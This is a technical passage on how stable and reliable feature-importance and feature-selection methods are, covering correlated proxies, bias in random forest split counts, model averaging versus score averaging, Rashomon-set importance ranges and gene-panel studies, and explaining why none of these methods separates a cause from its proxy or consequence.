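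Faletto and Bien ran 1,000 simulations, each with 200 observations of 100 features. Ten features were proxies, each with a 0.9 correlation with a hidden cause whose coefficient was 1.5. Ten others had weaker effects of their own, with coefficients from 1 down to 0.32, and the remaining 80 were noise. In their example dataset, many of the weak features were selected more often than the proxies. Across the simulations, stability selection tended to pick the weak features in order of their coefficients and leave out all the proxies. For most model sizes, stability selection predicted worse than lasso alone.

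Under the simulation's settings, a model predicts the outcome much less well without any of the proxies. The predictable part of the outcome has a variance of 5.18. A model with all ten weak features leaves 2.25 of this unexplained, and replacing the weakest feature with any one of the proxies reduces this to 0.53.

Stability selection also produced the most reproducible lists at most model sizes, because it consistently left out the proxies. An analyst who judged the methods by reproducibility alone would have preferred it.

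Noise can make important features rare even without duplicates. Werner (2022), in *Loss-guided Stability Selection*, notes that on very noisy data a procedure may select the relevant features in only a small share of subsamples, sometimes a smaller share than irrelevant ones. A strict threshold can then leave a model with no features. Werner instead tries several thresholds or list lengths and keeps the one whose model predicts held-out data best, but the analyst can then no longer set a limit on false selections in advance.

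### Features in every model that have no causal effect

In Faletto and Bien's model, only $Z$ affects the outcome, so neither proxy has a causal effect. If one proxy were deleted from the dataset, lasso would select the other in nearly every refit. Its selection frequency would rise from about one half to about one, even though its causal effect would still be zero.

A consequence of the outcome can recur even more reliably than the cause. Suppose the activity of a gene, $C$, raises the severity of a disease, $Y$, and the disease raises the level of a marker in the blood, $D$:

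$$Y=C+E,\qquad D=Y+F$$

$C$, $E$ and $F$ are independent. $C$ and $E$ have variance 1, and $F$ has variance 0.25. The gene explains 50% of the variance in severity and the marker explains 89%. The best linear prediction from both is

$$\hat Y=0.2\,C+0.8\,D$$

The marker's coefficient is four times the gene's, but a drug that lowered only the marker would not change the disease. One that lowered the gene's activity by one unit would lower severity by one unit.

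Lasso gives a similar result. In a large sample, with both features on the same scale, the marker enters first and remains the only selected feature until the penalty falls to a quarter of the level at which the marker entered. Below that, lasso selects both. The marker's selection frequency is therefore 1 at every penalty that selects anything, while the gene's is 0 over a wide range of those penalties.

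Data from more patients would not correct this, because the best possible predictor also relies on the marker. New seeds or a different learning algorithm would not correct it either, if the resulting models predict well.

Simulations that test selection methods can include the same situation without presenting it as an error. In *Approximate False Positive Rate Control in Selection Frequency for Random Forest*, Konukoglu and Ganz (2014) simulated maps of the thickness of the brain's cortex in which a disease thins one region, and measured how well a method finds that region. This is a sensible aim for locating the damage, but the thinning is an effect of the disease, so even a perfect result would not identify a cause.

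### Errors that all the models share

Averaging many models removes only the errors that differ between them. Let $\theta$ be the importance an analyst wants to know, and suppose that model $b$ gives the score

$$s_b=\theta+\delta+e_b$$

where $\delta$ is an error common to all the models and $e_b$ is the model's own error, independent of the others, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The average over $B$ models has an expected squared error of

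$$\delta^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{B}$$

With $\delta=0.3$ and $\sigma=0.5$, the mean squared error is 0.34 for one model and 0.0925 for 100, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.09. The standard error of the average falls from 0.5 to 0.05, so with 100 models a 95% interval around the average will almost always exclude the true value.

Whether models share an error depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. The blood marker's large coefficient correctly describes the best predictor, but it is wrong by the same amount in every good model as an estimate of the marker's causal effect.

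*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) tested how much importance explanations assign to a feature that has no effect on the outcome but has a correlation of 0.9 with the one feature that does. The inert feature received 6.8% of the total score from the single best model and 8.9% from DASH, a method that averages SHAP scores over independently trained models. The correct share was zero. Both methods gave most of the score to the real cause, but some of the averaged models relied partly on the inert feature. Because the scores measured only the size of each contribution, no model could offset this with a negative share.

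Better models reduce some shared errors. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* notes that averaging the scores of separate models lowers their variance but not the bias from each model's inaccurate predictions. Combining the models into one more accurate predictor can reduce that bias. This would not help with the blood marker, because even the most accurate predictor uses it heavily.

For the same reason, agreement between different algorithms is weaker evidence than it seems. Any algorithm that predicts well will tend to use the marker. Some families of algorithms also share a technical bias that can favour features unrelated to the outcome.

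### Features with many possible splits

A decision tree repeatedly divides the patients into two groups using one feature at a time. At each step, it tries the possible splits on the available features and keeps the one that best separates the outcomes in the training data. A feature with many possible splits has more chances to separate them well by luck. A feature with two categories allows only one split, while one with four unordered categories allows seven and one with 20 allows 524,287.

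Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, studied this effect in random forests, which build each tree on a bootstrap sample and consider only a random subset of the features at each split. They simulated 120 observations of five features unrelated to the outcome: one continuous, and four with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. Across 1,000 simulations, the forest still selected features with more categories more often. Gini importance, which adds up how much a feature's splits improve the separation of the classes, was even more biased.

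They then made only the two-category feature informative. Even when the chance of a positive outcome was 30% in one category and 70% in the other, selection counts from the standard forest did not single out that feature. Permutation importance did better because it averages about zero for an uninformative feature. But its values varied most for the features with many categories, so one of them could rank first in a single analysis. The table shows how often permutation importance ranked the informative feature first; guessing would do so 20% of the time.

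| Chance of a positive outcome in the two categories | Standard forest, bootstrap | Corrected forest, subsampling |
|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 19% | 37% |
| 40% and 60% | 41% | 73% |
| 35% and 65% | 70% | 94% |
| 30% and 70% | 93% | 99% |

The corrected forest tests each feature's association with the outcome before looking for a split, using a p-value that allows for the number of categories. Strobl and colleagues found that this did not remove the bias when the trees were trained on bootstrap samples. As in the lung-cancer study, repeated patients made chance patterns look stronger, especially in categories with few patients. A larger dataset does not solve the problem, because the bootstrap samples grow with it. Subsampling without replacement removed the bias. On a dataset of 876 RNA sites, the corrected forest took 4.8 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for the standard one.

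The estimated improvement from each split also contributes to the bias, in addition to the choice of split. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) explains that this estimate is too high for features with many values, particularly deep in a tree, where few observations remain. Consistent with this, *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (2019) derives a limit on the average importance of a noise feature that rises with tree depth and falls as the minimum number of observations in a final group increases. Shallower trees with larger final groups therefore reduce the bias.

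The bias matters most when a dataset mixes different kinds of features. *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods* (2019) gives an example in which gender may predict well but seem unimportant next to age because gender allows only one split. Most gene-expression studies use only continuous features, and Strobl and colleagues say their findings do not affect such studies. A study that also includes sex, tumour stage and hospital would be affected.

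*Unbiased Gradient Boosting Decision Tree with Unbiased Feature Importance* (2023) shows on synthetic data that boosted trees have the same bias toward features with many distinct values. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) reports that the number of distinct values also influences mutual information, a common score for ranking features before fitting any model. If a random forest, boosted trees and a mutual-information ranking all put the same many-valued feature first, they may agree because they share this bias.

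Correlation can also raise a feature's selection count in a random forest, whereas in lasso it would divide selections among the correlated features. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, found that trees tend to select correlated predictors. This is partly because each split considers only a random subset of the features. If the subset is three of nine features, a cause is missing from 75% of the splits where its proxy is available, and the proxy may be the best choice at those splits.

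### A threshold for selection counts in forests

Konukoglu and Ganz offer a quick way to judge whether a selection count in a forest is higher than chance. They count splits, not models. If no feature has any relation to the outcome and each of $p$ features is equally likely to win each of the forest's $N$ splits, then a feature wins $k$ of them with probability

$$P(k)=\binom{N}{k}\left(\frac1p\right)^k\left(1-\frac1p\right)^{N-k}$$

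The analyst sets the threshold at the lowest count that an irrelevant feature would reach with no more than a chosen probability. For example, a forest with 10,000 splits and 5,000 features gives each feature two splits on average. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a feature needs at least seven splits to pass. An irrelevant feature has a 0.45% chance of reaching seven, so about 23 irrelevant features would still pass.

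The usual alternative is to shuffle the outcomes many times and refit the forest each time. With 250 samples and 5,000 features, this took 22 hours, while the formula took about a second. With 100 samples, 5,000 features and no real signal, the formula selected 1.5% of the features, above the 1% target. When 2% of the features were relevant, the formula selected 0.2% of the irrelevant features and missed 19% of the relevant ones, while shuffling selected 0.1% and missed 27.5%.

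The formula's main weakness is that it assumes equal chances. Strong correlations between features and chance patterns in small samples can violate this assumption. Different numbers of possible splits violate it too, unless the analyst uses a forest that corrects for them. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) provides such a correction for Gini importance, and it is almost as fast as the standard calculation. These methods remove false signals that come from the algorithm, but a feature that is a consequence of the disease would still pass, since it really is related to the outcome.

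### Counting clusters of features

Faletto and Bien deal with vote splitting by counting how often lasso selects clusters of related features. A cluster counts as selected in a subsample if lasso selects at least one of its members. In their two-proxy example, the cluster $\{X_1,X_2\}$ is selected in nearly every subsample, although each member is selected in only about half. Shah and Samworth's limit on false selections still holds when applied to clusters instead of features.

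The method then averages a cluster's members into one new feature, which can predict better than any single member because the members' measurement errors partly cancel. The best weights are inversely proportional to each proxy's error variance. Analysts rarely know these variances, so one version of the method weights members by their selection frequencies. In a simulation with five proxies correlated 0.9 with the hidden cause and ten correlated 0.5, this version predicted better than equal weighting. Within a cluster, selection frequency can therefore help identify the less noisy proxies.

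The analyst has to supply the clusters. In their simulations, Faletto and Bien gave the method the correct clusters, which a real study would not have. They also tested it with estimated clusters, using 1,000 genetic variants from 1,058 samples of the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana* to predict flowering time. In that test, the version with frequency weights gave the most accurate model.

Wrong clusters can create false signals. Suppose someone groups 50 unrelated noise features, and lasso selects each independently in 2% of subsamples. At least one will appear in 64% of subsamples, so the cluster would pass a threshold of 0.6 although none of its members is relevant. Some relationships among features also don't fit any division into clusters well. For example, a feature that is nearly the sum of three others may be only moderately correlated with each.

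### Comparing the information in selected features

Zhang, Bien and Taeb (2025), in *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors*, measure how much of a feature's information each selected set contains, instead of grouping features into clusters. In their breast-cancer example, the genes H3F3A and EIF5B have a correlation of 0.974, and IL1RN and IAPP a correlation of 0.994. A model that uses H3F3A and IL1RN therefore makes very similar predictions to one that uses EIF5B and IAPP, even though the two share no genes.

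Their method compares subspaces. The subspace of a set of features contains every pattern of values that a weighted sum of those features can produce. For a single feature $j$, the stability score is

$$\pi(\{j\})=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}R^2_{j\mid S^{(b)}}$$

where $R^2_{j\mid S^{(b)}}$ is the share of the feature's variance that a linear regression on the features selected in subsample $b$ can reproduce. It is 1 whenever the set includes the feature itself. If all features are uncorrelated, the score equals the ordinary selection frequency.

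Suppose half of the subsamples select only H3F3A and the other half select only EIF5B. Each gene then has a selection frequency of 0.5 but a subspace score of $(1+0.974^2)/2$, or about 0.97.

Two stable features do not necessarily make a stable set. The score of a set is the lowest score of any weighted combination of its features. For H3F3A and EIF5B together, the lowest-scoring combination is the small difference between them, which models with only one of the genes barely capture. The pair scores $(1-0.974)/2$, or 0.013. The search algorithm adds features one at a time while the set's score stays above a threshold. It therefore keeps one gene from such a pair and can return several alternative sets instead of a single list.

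In one simulation with a threshold of 0.8, ordinary stability selection returned no features and had a test error of 17.38. Cluster stability selection returned eight features with an error of 9.20, and the subspace method returned 12 with an error of 0.32. In a second, noisier simulation, the differences were smaller and depended on the underlying selection procedure. With a procedure that limits the number of features directly, the errors were 0.34, 0.26 and 0.19, in the same order. With lasso, all three methods had an error of 0.19.

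The method works without clusters, but it needs a stability threshold and a roughly linear relationship. It is guaranteed to find good sets only if the underlying procedure selects at least one feature from every relevant group in every subsample. An exhaustive search is too slow with many features, so the algorithm follows random paths or always adds the most stable candidate. It can still miss features with small effects. In the second simulation, none of the 100 sets found with a threshold of 0.7 included any of the five such features.

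In a third approach, *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) replaces the features with uncorrelated columns before selection, which makes lasso's selections more stable. But stable selection of a transformed column does not show which of two near-duplicate features is the cause.

### Why these corrections do not separate a cause from its proxy

Zhang and colleagues define false positives so that a close proxy counts as almost correct. If H3F3A were the true feature and a method chose EIF5B, the amount of false positives would be $1-0.974^2$, or 0.05. This is reasonable for prediction, because the choice between the genes hardly matters, but choosing the wrong gene could be a complete error for a laboratory that plans to switch one of them off.

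Cluster frequencies and subspace scores are calculated only from the feature values and the sets of features that the models selected. If a cause and its proxy have identical values in every patient, no calculation on those data can tell them apart. If their values differ slightly, a large enough dataset may show which predicts better, but the better predictor is not necessarily the cause.

The gene $C$ and the blood marker $D$ from the earlier example have a correlation of 0.67. In the plant study, Faletto and Bien joined features with correlations above 0.5, a rule that would put the gene and the marker in one cluster. The cluster's high frequency would not show which member to treat, and weighting the members by frequency would give the marker more weight than the gene at any penalty where lasso sometimes leaves out the gene. The subspace method has the same difficulty. When every model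 selects only the marker, the marker scores 1 and the gene scores 0.44. To recognise the marker as a consequence of the disease, a researcher would need other information, such as evidence that its level rises only after the disease begins, or an experiment in which changing the marker does not change the disease.

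## Averaging importance scores compared with explaining an averaged model

When correlated features split the selections between models, an analyst can average the models' importance scores, or average their predictions and score the single combined model. For $B$ models $f_1,\dots,f_B$, where $\psi(f,j)$ is the importance of feature $j$ in model $f$, the two results are

$$\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\psi(f_b,j)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\psi\Big(\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}f_b,\;j\Big)$$

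Averaging importance scores across models and explaining the averaged model can give widely different results, because many importance measures use squared errors, and the averaged model's squared error differs from the average of the individual models' squared errors.

### Two models of a simple sum

Suppose an outcome is the sum of two features, $y=x_1+x_2$. Each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. One training run produces the model $2x_1$ and another produces $2x_2$. Each model has a mean squared error of 0.2, while the outcome has a variance of 3.8, so each explains about 95% of the variance. The average of the two models is $x_1+x_2$, which equals $y$.

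Shuffling $x_1$ raises the error of the model $2x_1$ from 0.2 to 7.8, a permutation score of 7.6. The model $2x_2$ does not use $x_1$, so the score there is 0, and the average of the two scores is 3.8. In the averaged model, shuffling $x_1$ raises the error from 0 to 2, so the score is 2, the same as under the true function.

The difference can change how features rank. Suppose the outcome also includes $1.2x_3$, where $x_3$ is an independent feature with variance 1, and both models capture this term exactly. The permutation score of $x_3$ is then 2.88 in both models and in their average. It ranks below $x_1$ and $x_2$ if the analyst averages scores, and above them if the analyst averages models.

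The table compares the two operations for $x_1$ in the original two-feature example, using five measures. SAGE uses the Shapley formula to divide a model's predictive value among the features. Conditional feature importance (CFI) resembles permutation importance but replaces $x_1$ only with values that are plausible given $x_2$. The SHAP row assumes normally distributed features.

| Measure | Average of the two models' scores | Score of the averaged model |
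|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 3.8 | 2 |
| LOCO | −0.01 | 0.19 |
| SAGE | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| CFI | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.80 | 0.80 |

LOCO gives the most misleading average. The best model without $x_1$ is $1.9x_2$, with an error of 0.19. Both original models have an error of 0.2, so removing $x_1$ and refitting lowers the error slightly, which makes $x_1$ look useless.

For SHAP, averaging the signed scores of individual models always gives the same result as explaining the averaged model, because the Shapley values of an averaged model are the averages of the individual models' Shapley values. The results can differ when the scores are converted to absolute values, because opposite effects in different models partly cancel in the averaged model but not in an average of absolute values.

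### How errors in the models affect the scores

In *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, Paillard and colleagues trace errors in importance scores to a model's *excess risk*, the amount by which its expected loss exceeds that of the best possible predictor. For LOCO, they show that the error in the score of feature $j$ is

$$\hat\psi_j-\psi_j=\mathcal{E}^{-j}-\mathcal{E}+O_P(n^{-1/2})$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the excess risk of the full model and $\mathcal{E}^{-j}$ is the excess risk of the model refitted without the feature. The last term is sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of observations. In the example, $\mathcal{E}$ is 0.2 and $\mathcal{E}^{-j}$ is 0, so the LOCO score is 0.2 too low.

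Earlier theory assumed that excess risk shrinks faster than sampling error, so analysts could ignore excess risk in large samples. Paillard and colleagues argue that neural networks and random forests usually learn too slowly for this assumption to hold, especially with many features, and that excess risk is then the main source of error.

Averaging scores leaves the average excess risk unchanged. Averaging predictions reduces it, by Jensen's inequality: if the loss is convex, as squared error is, the loss of an average prediction is no greater than the average loss of the separate predictions. So

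$$\mathcal{E}\Big(\frac1B\sum_b f_b\Big)\le\frac1B\sum_b\mathcal{E}(f_b)$$

For squared error, the reduction from averaging equals the average squared distance between the models' predictions and their mean. Averaging therefore helps more when the models' predictions differ more. In the example, the two models err in opposite directions, and averaging them removes all the excess risk.

The paper also gives a formula for how much averaging reduces the error. If the outputs of any two models have correlation $r$, averaging $B$ models multiplies the LOCO error by $r+(1-r)/B$, apart from sampling error. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, 55% of the error remains. The derivation assumes that the systematic biases of the full and reduced models cancel, which may not be true.

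Jensen's inequality does not guarantee that averaging models gives a better LOCO score either, because the score's error is the difference between two excess risks. If the two were equal, they would cancel in the averaged scores, and an ensemble that reduced only one of them would make the estimate worse. The case for averaging models therefore also depends on experiments.

### Tests on known functions and on blood proteins

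Paillard and colleagues used three standard test functions with 20 features each. Friedman 1 is the sum of a sine of a product, a squared term and two linear terms. The Ishigami function combines sines with a fourth power, and the G-function multiplies terms of decreasing influence. They added as much noise as signal and calculated reference importances from models fitted to 100,000 observations.

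For both random forests and neural networks, LOCO and SAGE scores from the averaged model were closer to the reference values than averaged scores were, and they separated relevant from irrelevant features better. The advantage was larger when the models came from bootstrap samples than when only the random choices in training differed. In the second case, neural networks gained more than forests, probably because they are sensitive to their starting weights. Averaging scores sometimes reduced variance more, but its larger bias outweighed this benefit.

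Explaining an averaged model instead of averaging importance scores had a negligible benefit for CFI and a barely visible one for permutation importance, even though the averaged models predicted much better. Both measures run the same model on original and altered data, so most of the model's excess risk cancels. For integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up a model's sensitivity to a feature along a path from a baseline input, averaging the scores and explaining the averaged model are mathematically identical.

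The permutation result is consistent with the example above, where averaging scores nearly doubled the importance of $x_1$, because the features in that example are much more strongly correlated. On the original data, the mean squared distance between $2x_1$ and the true function is 0.2. On the shuffled data it is 2, because shuffling creates combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$ that almost never occur together. This increase of 1.8 is exactly the gap between 3.8 and 2. The features of Friedman 1 are independent and those of the other two functions have a correlation of only 0.3, so these benchmarks provide little evidence about permutation scores for near-duplicates.

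The largest real dataset in the paper comes from the UK Biobank, a health study of volunteers, and covers 2,922 blood proteins in 46,382 people. To predict body mass index, the team kept the 50 proteins with the strongest individual associations and trained ten boosted-tree models on bootstrap samples, with different settings. The averaged model explained 62% of the variance, compared with 54% for a typical single model.

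Both ways of combining the models ranked known markers of obesity highly, including leptin. The averaged model also gave clear importance to IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, two proteins that bind insulin-like growth factors, but their averaged scores had error bars that largely overlapped zero. Earlier research supports a link between both proteins and body fat, but nobody knows the correct scores. Some of the ten models used extreme settings that tend to overfit, which favours averaging the models. Fat cells produce leptin, so its high score partly reflects an effect of body weight.

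A breast-cancer test, using data on 50 genes in 572 patients, had a clearer answer. Earlier studies had linked ten of the genes to differences between tumour subtypes. The team shuffled the values of the other 40 across patients to break their link to the subtypes. LOCO scores from the averaged model recovered the ten genes sooner than averaged scores did. But as in the riboflavin experiment, shuffling removed the proxies that make real gene data difficult.

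### Why no ranking can agree with every model

However an analyst combines the models, the final ranking may contradict some of them. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, formalize this in a theorem about three properties of rankings. A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it places feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever the model gives $j$ the higher score. It is *stable* if the same ranking applies to every model. It is *complete* if it ranks every pair of features without ties.

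The theorem assumes that two models score some pair of features in opposite orders, as $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ do. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, say $x_1$. If the ranking is stable, $x_1$ also comes first for the model $2x_2$. But that model gives $x_2$ the higher score, so the ranking is not faithful to it. Putting $x_2$ first causes the same problem for the model $2x_1$, so no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete.

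The paper presents this as a choice of two properties out of faithfulness, stability and completeness, but its definition of faithfulness is too strict for that. Faithfulness to both models would require ranking $x_1$ above $x_2$ and $x_2$ above $x_1$, so no stable ranking could be faithful, even an incomplete one. The trade-off holds if faithfulness only means never reversing a model's order, because a ranking can then be faithful to every model by leaving $x_1$ and $x_2$ tied.

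This core result needs no assumptions about the training algorithm or the strength of the correlation. The proof is valid, and Caraker and colleagues also checked it in the proof assistant Lean. But the result assumes that models disagree, so its practical importance depends on how often good models do.

If exchanging two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, every model that favours one feature has a mirror image that favours the other and predicts equally well. If the training algorithm also treats the features alike and never gives them equal importance scores, the trained models will disagree about which matters more, and each feature will rank above the other in half of the models on average.

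High correlation alone does not make the order of two features' importance unstable across models. In a dataset of 32,581 loans, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order was stable because age contributed about three times as much. Among measurements of breast tumours, the largest perimeter and the largest area had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order flipped in 48% of models.

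### What depends on assumptions about training

Several other results in the paper rely on axioms about how algorithms behave. Lean can verify that a conclusion follows from those axioms, but only measurements can show whether real algorithms obey them.

For boosted trees, the axioms state that one of two correlated features happens to enter the first tree, after which only a share $1-\rho^2$ of the other's information is new, where $\rho$ is their correlation. Out of $T$ splits, the first feature receives $T/(2-\rho^2)$ and the second $(1-\rho^2)T/(2-\rho^2)$. If importance is proportional to the number of splits, the ratio of their scores is

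$$\frac{\psi_{\text{first}}}{\psi_{\text{second}}}=\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

The formula implies that one of two nearly identical features can look many times more important than the other. Caraker and colleagues compared it with the split counts of real boosted trees:

| Correlation | Predicted ratio | Measured, one split per tree | Measured, trees six levels deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.65 |
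| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.74 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.90 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 2.03 |

At a correlation of 0.95, the formula overstates the ratio about fivefold. A correction factor fitted to the data improves the match for one-split trees. Importance was also not closely proportional to split counts, since the score per split varied by about 35% in one-split trees and 66% in deeper ones. The axioms predict the direction of the effect, but they predict its size in a real model poorly.

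To find out how common unstable rankings are, the team trained 20 boosted-tree models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models ranked the two features in the opposite order from the majority. Fifty-two datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

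A single pair is enough for a dataset to count as unstable, and large datasets contain thousands of pairs. The survey therefore doesn't support the claim in the paper's introduction that the most important feature changes in 68% of datasets. The paper also calls 68% a lower bound, because 20 models will often miss a pair that flips slightly more than 10% of the time. But the survey can also overcount, because a pair that flips only 5% of the time has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold, by the paper's calculation. A dataset with hundreds of such pairs would probably contain at least one that does.

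### Averaging SHAP scores over 25 or more models

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging each feature's mean absolute SHAP value across models with DASH, the method from the previous section. The model in use stays the same. The average scores of interchangeable features converge to the same value, so DASH can report them as tied. DASH gives up completeness for stability.

They advise using at least 25 models. On simulated data with correlations of 0.9, this reduced the flip rate within groups of correlated features from 18.7% to 3.7%. The number of models an analyst needs, $M$, depends on the average gap $\Delta$ between two features' scores and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of that gap across models. For normally distributed gaps, averages put the pair in the wrong order no more than 5% of the time if

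$$M\ge2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

A gap of half a standard deviation requires 11 models. For tumour perimeter and area, the gap is about 0.15 standard deviations, which requires 120. With 25 models, this pair still flipped 29.8% of the time. The paper reports no flips with 50 models, but the team had trained only 50, so it had one average and nothing to compare it with. The formula predicts a flip rate of about 14% for 50 models.

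If two features have equal expected scores, their averages over any finite number of models will still differ slightly by chance, so sorting by average ranks them arbitrarily. The paper therefore tests each pair of features and calls it a tie when the average gap is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A tie may only mean that the analyst trained too few models to detect a small gap.

The paper also states that no unbiased method can be more precise than this average. The proof uses a variance bound that applies to normally distributed scores. The paper recommends the median when a few models give outlying scores.

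### Why the two recommendations differ

The two papers make opposite recommendations because they estimate different quantities. Paillard and colleagues want to measure how important a feature is to the best possible predictor. They treat each fitted model as an imperfect approximation of that predictor, so a better approximation gives a more accurate score. Caraker and colleagues want to measure a feature's average importance across the models that a training procedure produces. The mean of the individual models' scores is, by definition, an unbiased estimate of this average.

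In the first example, the permutation score of $x_1$ is 2 for the best predictor and 3.8 on average across the two models. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. If a hospital uses the model $2x_1$, its staff need a third number, 7.6, which measures how much that model relies on $x_1$.

The choice matters most for LOCO, and for permutation importance when features are strongly correlated. With SHAP, the measure DASH uses, the two operations differ only where models disagree about the direction of a feature's effect. A researcher studying a disease would usually want the first quantity, because an algorithm's errors are of no biological interest. Neither quantity is a causal effect, since both would be high for the blood marker in the previous section.

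### Averaging the scores of deep networks

Training a neural network also produces models to average, because each stage of training gives a slightly different network. Gyawali, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembling improves stability and power of feature selection for deep learning models*, trained networks five times from different starting weights on the image collections MNIST and CIFAR-10. They scored every pixel value with three attribution methods. Scores from the best network in each run had little correlation across the five runs. Averaging the scores over all stages of training raised the correlation substantially on MNIST but only slightly on CIFAR-10. Scores were least stable for weak features and for features strongly correlated with others.

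Gyawali and colleagues point out that stable scores are of little use if they highlight inconsequential features. They therefore combine averaging with *knockoffs*, artificial copies of the features. The copies have the same correlations as the originals but carry no extra information about the outcome. The network trains on both. For each feature, the analyst subtracts the average score of the copy from that of the original:

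$$W_j=\bar Z_j-\bar Z_j^{\text{copy}}$$

An irrelevant feature is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so the number of features that lose by more than a given margin estimates how many irrelevant features win by more than that margin. If 20 features win by more than the margin and two lose by more than it, the standard method adds one to the losses as a precaution and estimates that at most 3 of the 20 winners, or 15%, are false. The analyst chooses the smallest margin that keeps this estimate below a target, which was 20% in these experiments.

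The full method averages scores from many networks across different settings and training stages, using only those that perform well. In simulations and three real applications, it selected more of the relevant features than the single best network did, and its selections were more consistent. Because the comparison with copies happens after the averaging, the limit on false selections still applies, provided the copies accurately reproduce the features' joint distribution.

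That limit applies to features that add no information about the outcome. Gyawali and colleagues say they aim to find features with a causal link to the labels, but knockoffs cannot establish one. The blood marker raised by the disease would score much higher than its knockoff copy, because it carries information about severity that no other feature has.

### Reporting a range of importance

A single average also hides how much a feature's importance varies among good models. *Model class reliance*, which Fisher and colleagues introduced in 2019, instead gives the feature's lowest and highest importance across the Rashomon set of near-best models.

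If the analyst accepts all mixtures of $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ with an error of up to 0.2, the permutation score of $x_1$ ranges from 0 to 7.6, so some acceptable mixtures do not use $x_1$. With a limit of 0.05, the score ranges from 0.55 to 4.35, so every acceptable mixture uses it. Whether acceptable mixtures need $x_1$ therefore depends on the error limit the analyst chooses. It also depends on the sample, because Rashomon sets can change greatly between bootstrap samples, as the first section showed.

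Donnelly and colleagues address the second problem with the Rashomon Importance Distribution. They draw $B$ bootstrap samples, find the Rashomon set $R_b$ for each, and calculate

$$\text{RID}_j(k)=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{\text{number of models in }R_b\text{ with }\psi(f,j)\le k}{\text{number of models in }R_b}$$

This is the share of good models in which the importance of feature $j$ is at most $k$, averaged across bootstrap samples. Each sample has equal weight, however many good models it has. An analyst can use the full distribution to find a typical importance, a range, or the share of good models in which the feature matters at all.

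They tested the method on four simulated problems with six to ten features. It separated all the relevant features from the irrelevant ones, but so did four simpler methods, including permutation importance in a random forest. It was better than those methods at estimating how important each feature was. To test this, they calculated a range for each feature's importance from one training dataset and checked whether it contained the feature's importance to the true function in 500 new datasets. The ranges did so 95% of the time, while each competing method almost always failed for at least one feature.

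The new method's ranges were also more reproducible. On the noisy problems, the median overlap between its ranges across 50 independent datasets was 0.69, where 1 means identical. The median was below 0.55 for model class reliance and for another method that uses only one Rashomon set.

The theoretical guarantee assumes that models with nearly the right loss also have nearly the right importances. This assumption fails when features are exact copies of each other, like the proteins $M$ and $P$ in the first section. The method also requires a complete list of good models, which in 2023 was possible only for a few model classes, such as small decision trees and linear models.

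Donnelly and colleagues applied the method to 14,614 HIV-infected cells from two donors to find genes that predict how much viral RNA a cell produces. The leading gene was LINC00486, which earlier research had not connected with HIV. On average across the bootstrap samples, its importance was above zero in 78.4% of good models. They take this as evidence that good models need the gene, but their own calculation of model class reliance contradicts that reading, because the range of importance across good models included zero in 96.2% of the bootstrap samples. Most good models use LINC00486, but those ranges are compatible with a good model that doesn't. Resampling cells from two donors also provides little information about variation between people, and the team did not change the gene's activity. They present the result as a lead for future experiments.

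### Ranking only what all good models agree on

An analyst can also keep only the comparisons that every good model agrees on. The result is a *partial order*, a ranking that leaves some pairs undecided. Caraker and colleagues report that Laberge and colleagues studied this kind of consensus in 2023 and concluded that rankings across good models are inherently partial.

Suppose every acceptable mixture in the example also gave a third feature a score of 8. Since $x_1$ and $x_2$ never score above 7.6, the partial order would put the third feature first and leave the order of the other two undecided. This would imply only that good models disagree about the order of $x_1$ and $x_2$, whereas a tie between their averages would imply that they are equally important.

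Requiring unanimity also avoids the cycles that majority votes can produce. Suppose three models rank features A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so the majority votes give no consistent ranking. Unanimous comparisons can't form a cycle, because if every model puts A above B and B above C, every model also puts A above C.

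However, one unusual model can remove a comparison that thousands of others support. Widening the tolerance admits more such models and leaves fewer comparisons, but narrowing it may exclude models that would predict just as well on new data.

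## Gene panels and other real datasets where the true answer is unknown

Nobody has a list of the genes that matter in a real cancer, so researchers can't check a selection method against the true answer as they can in a simulation. They can only compare analyses of the same disease, and by the early 2000s these comparisons had shown that equally predictive gene lists could share almost no genes.

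### Equally predictive lists with few shared genes

In 2002, van 't Veer and colleagues published a list of 70 genes whose activity in breast tumours predicted whether the cancer would spread within five years. Other teams published lists for similar purposes. One list of 456 genes and another of 231 had only 17 in common. The teams used different patients, laboratory methods and statistics, any of which could have explained the mismatch.

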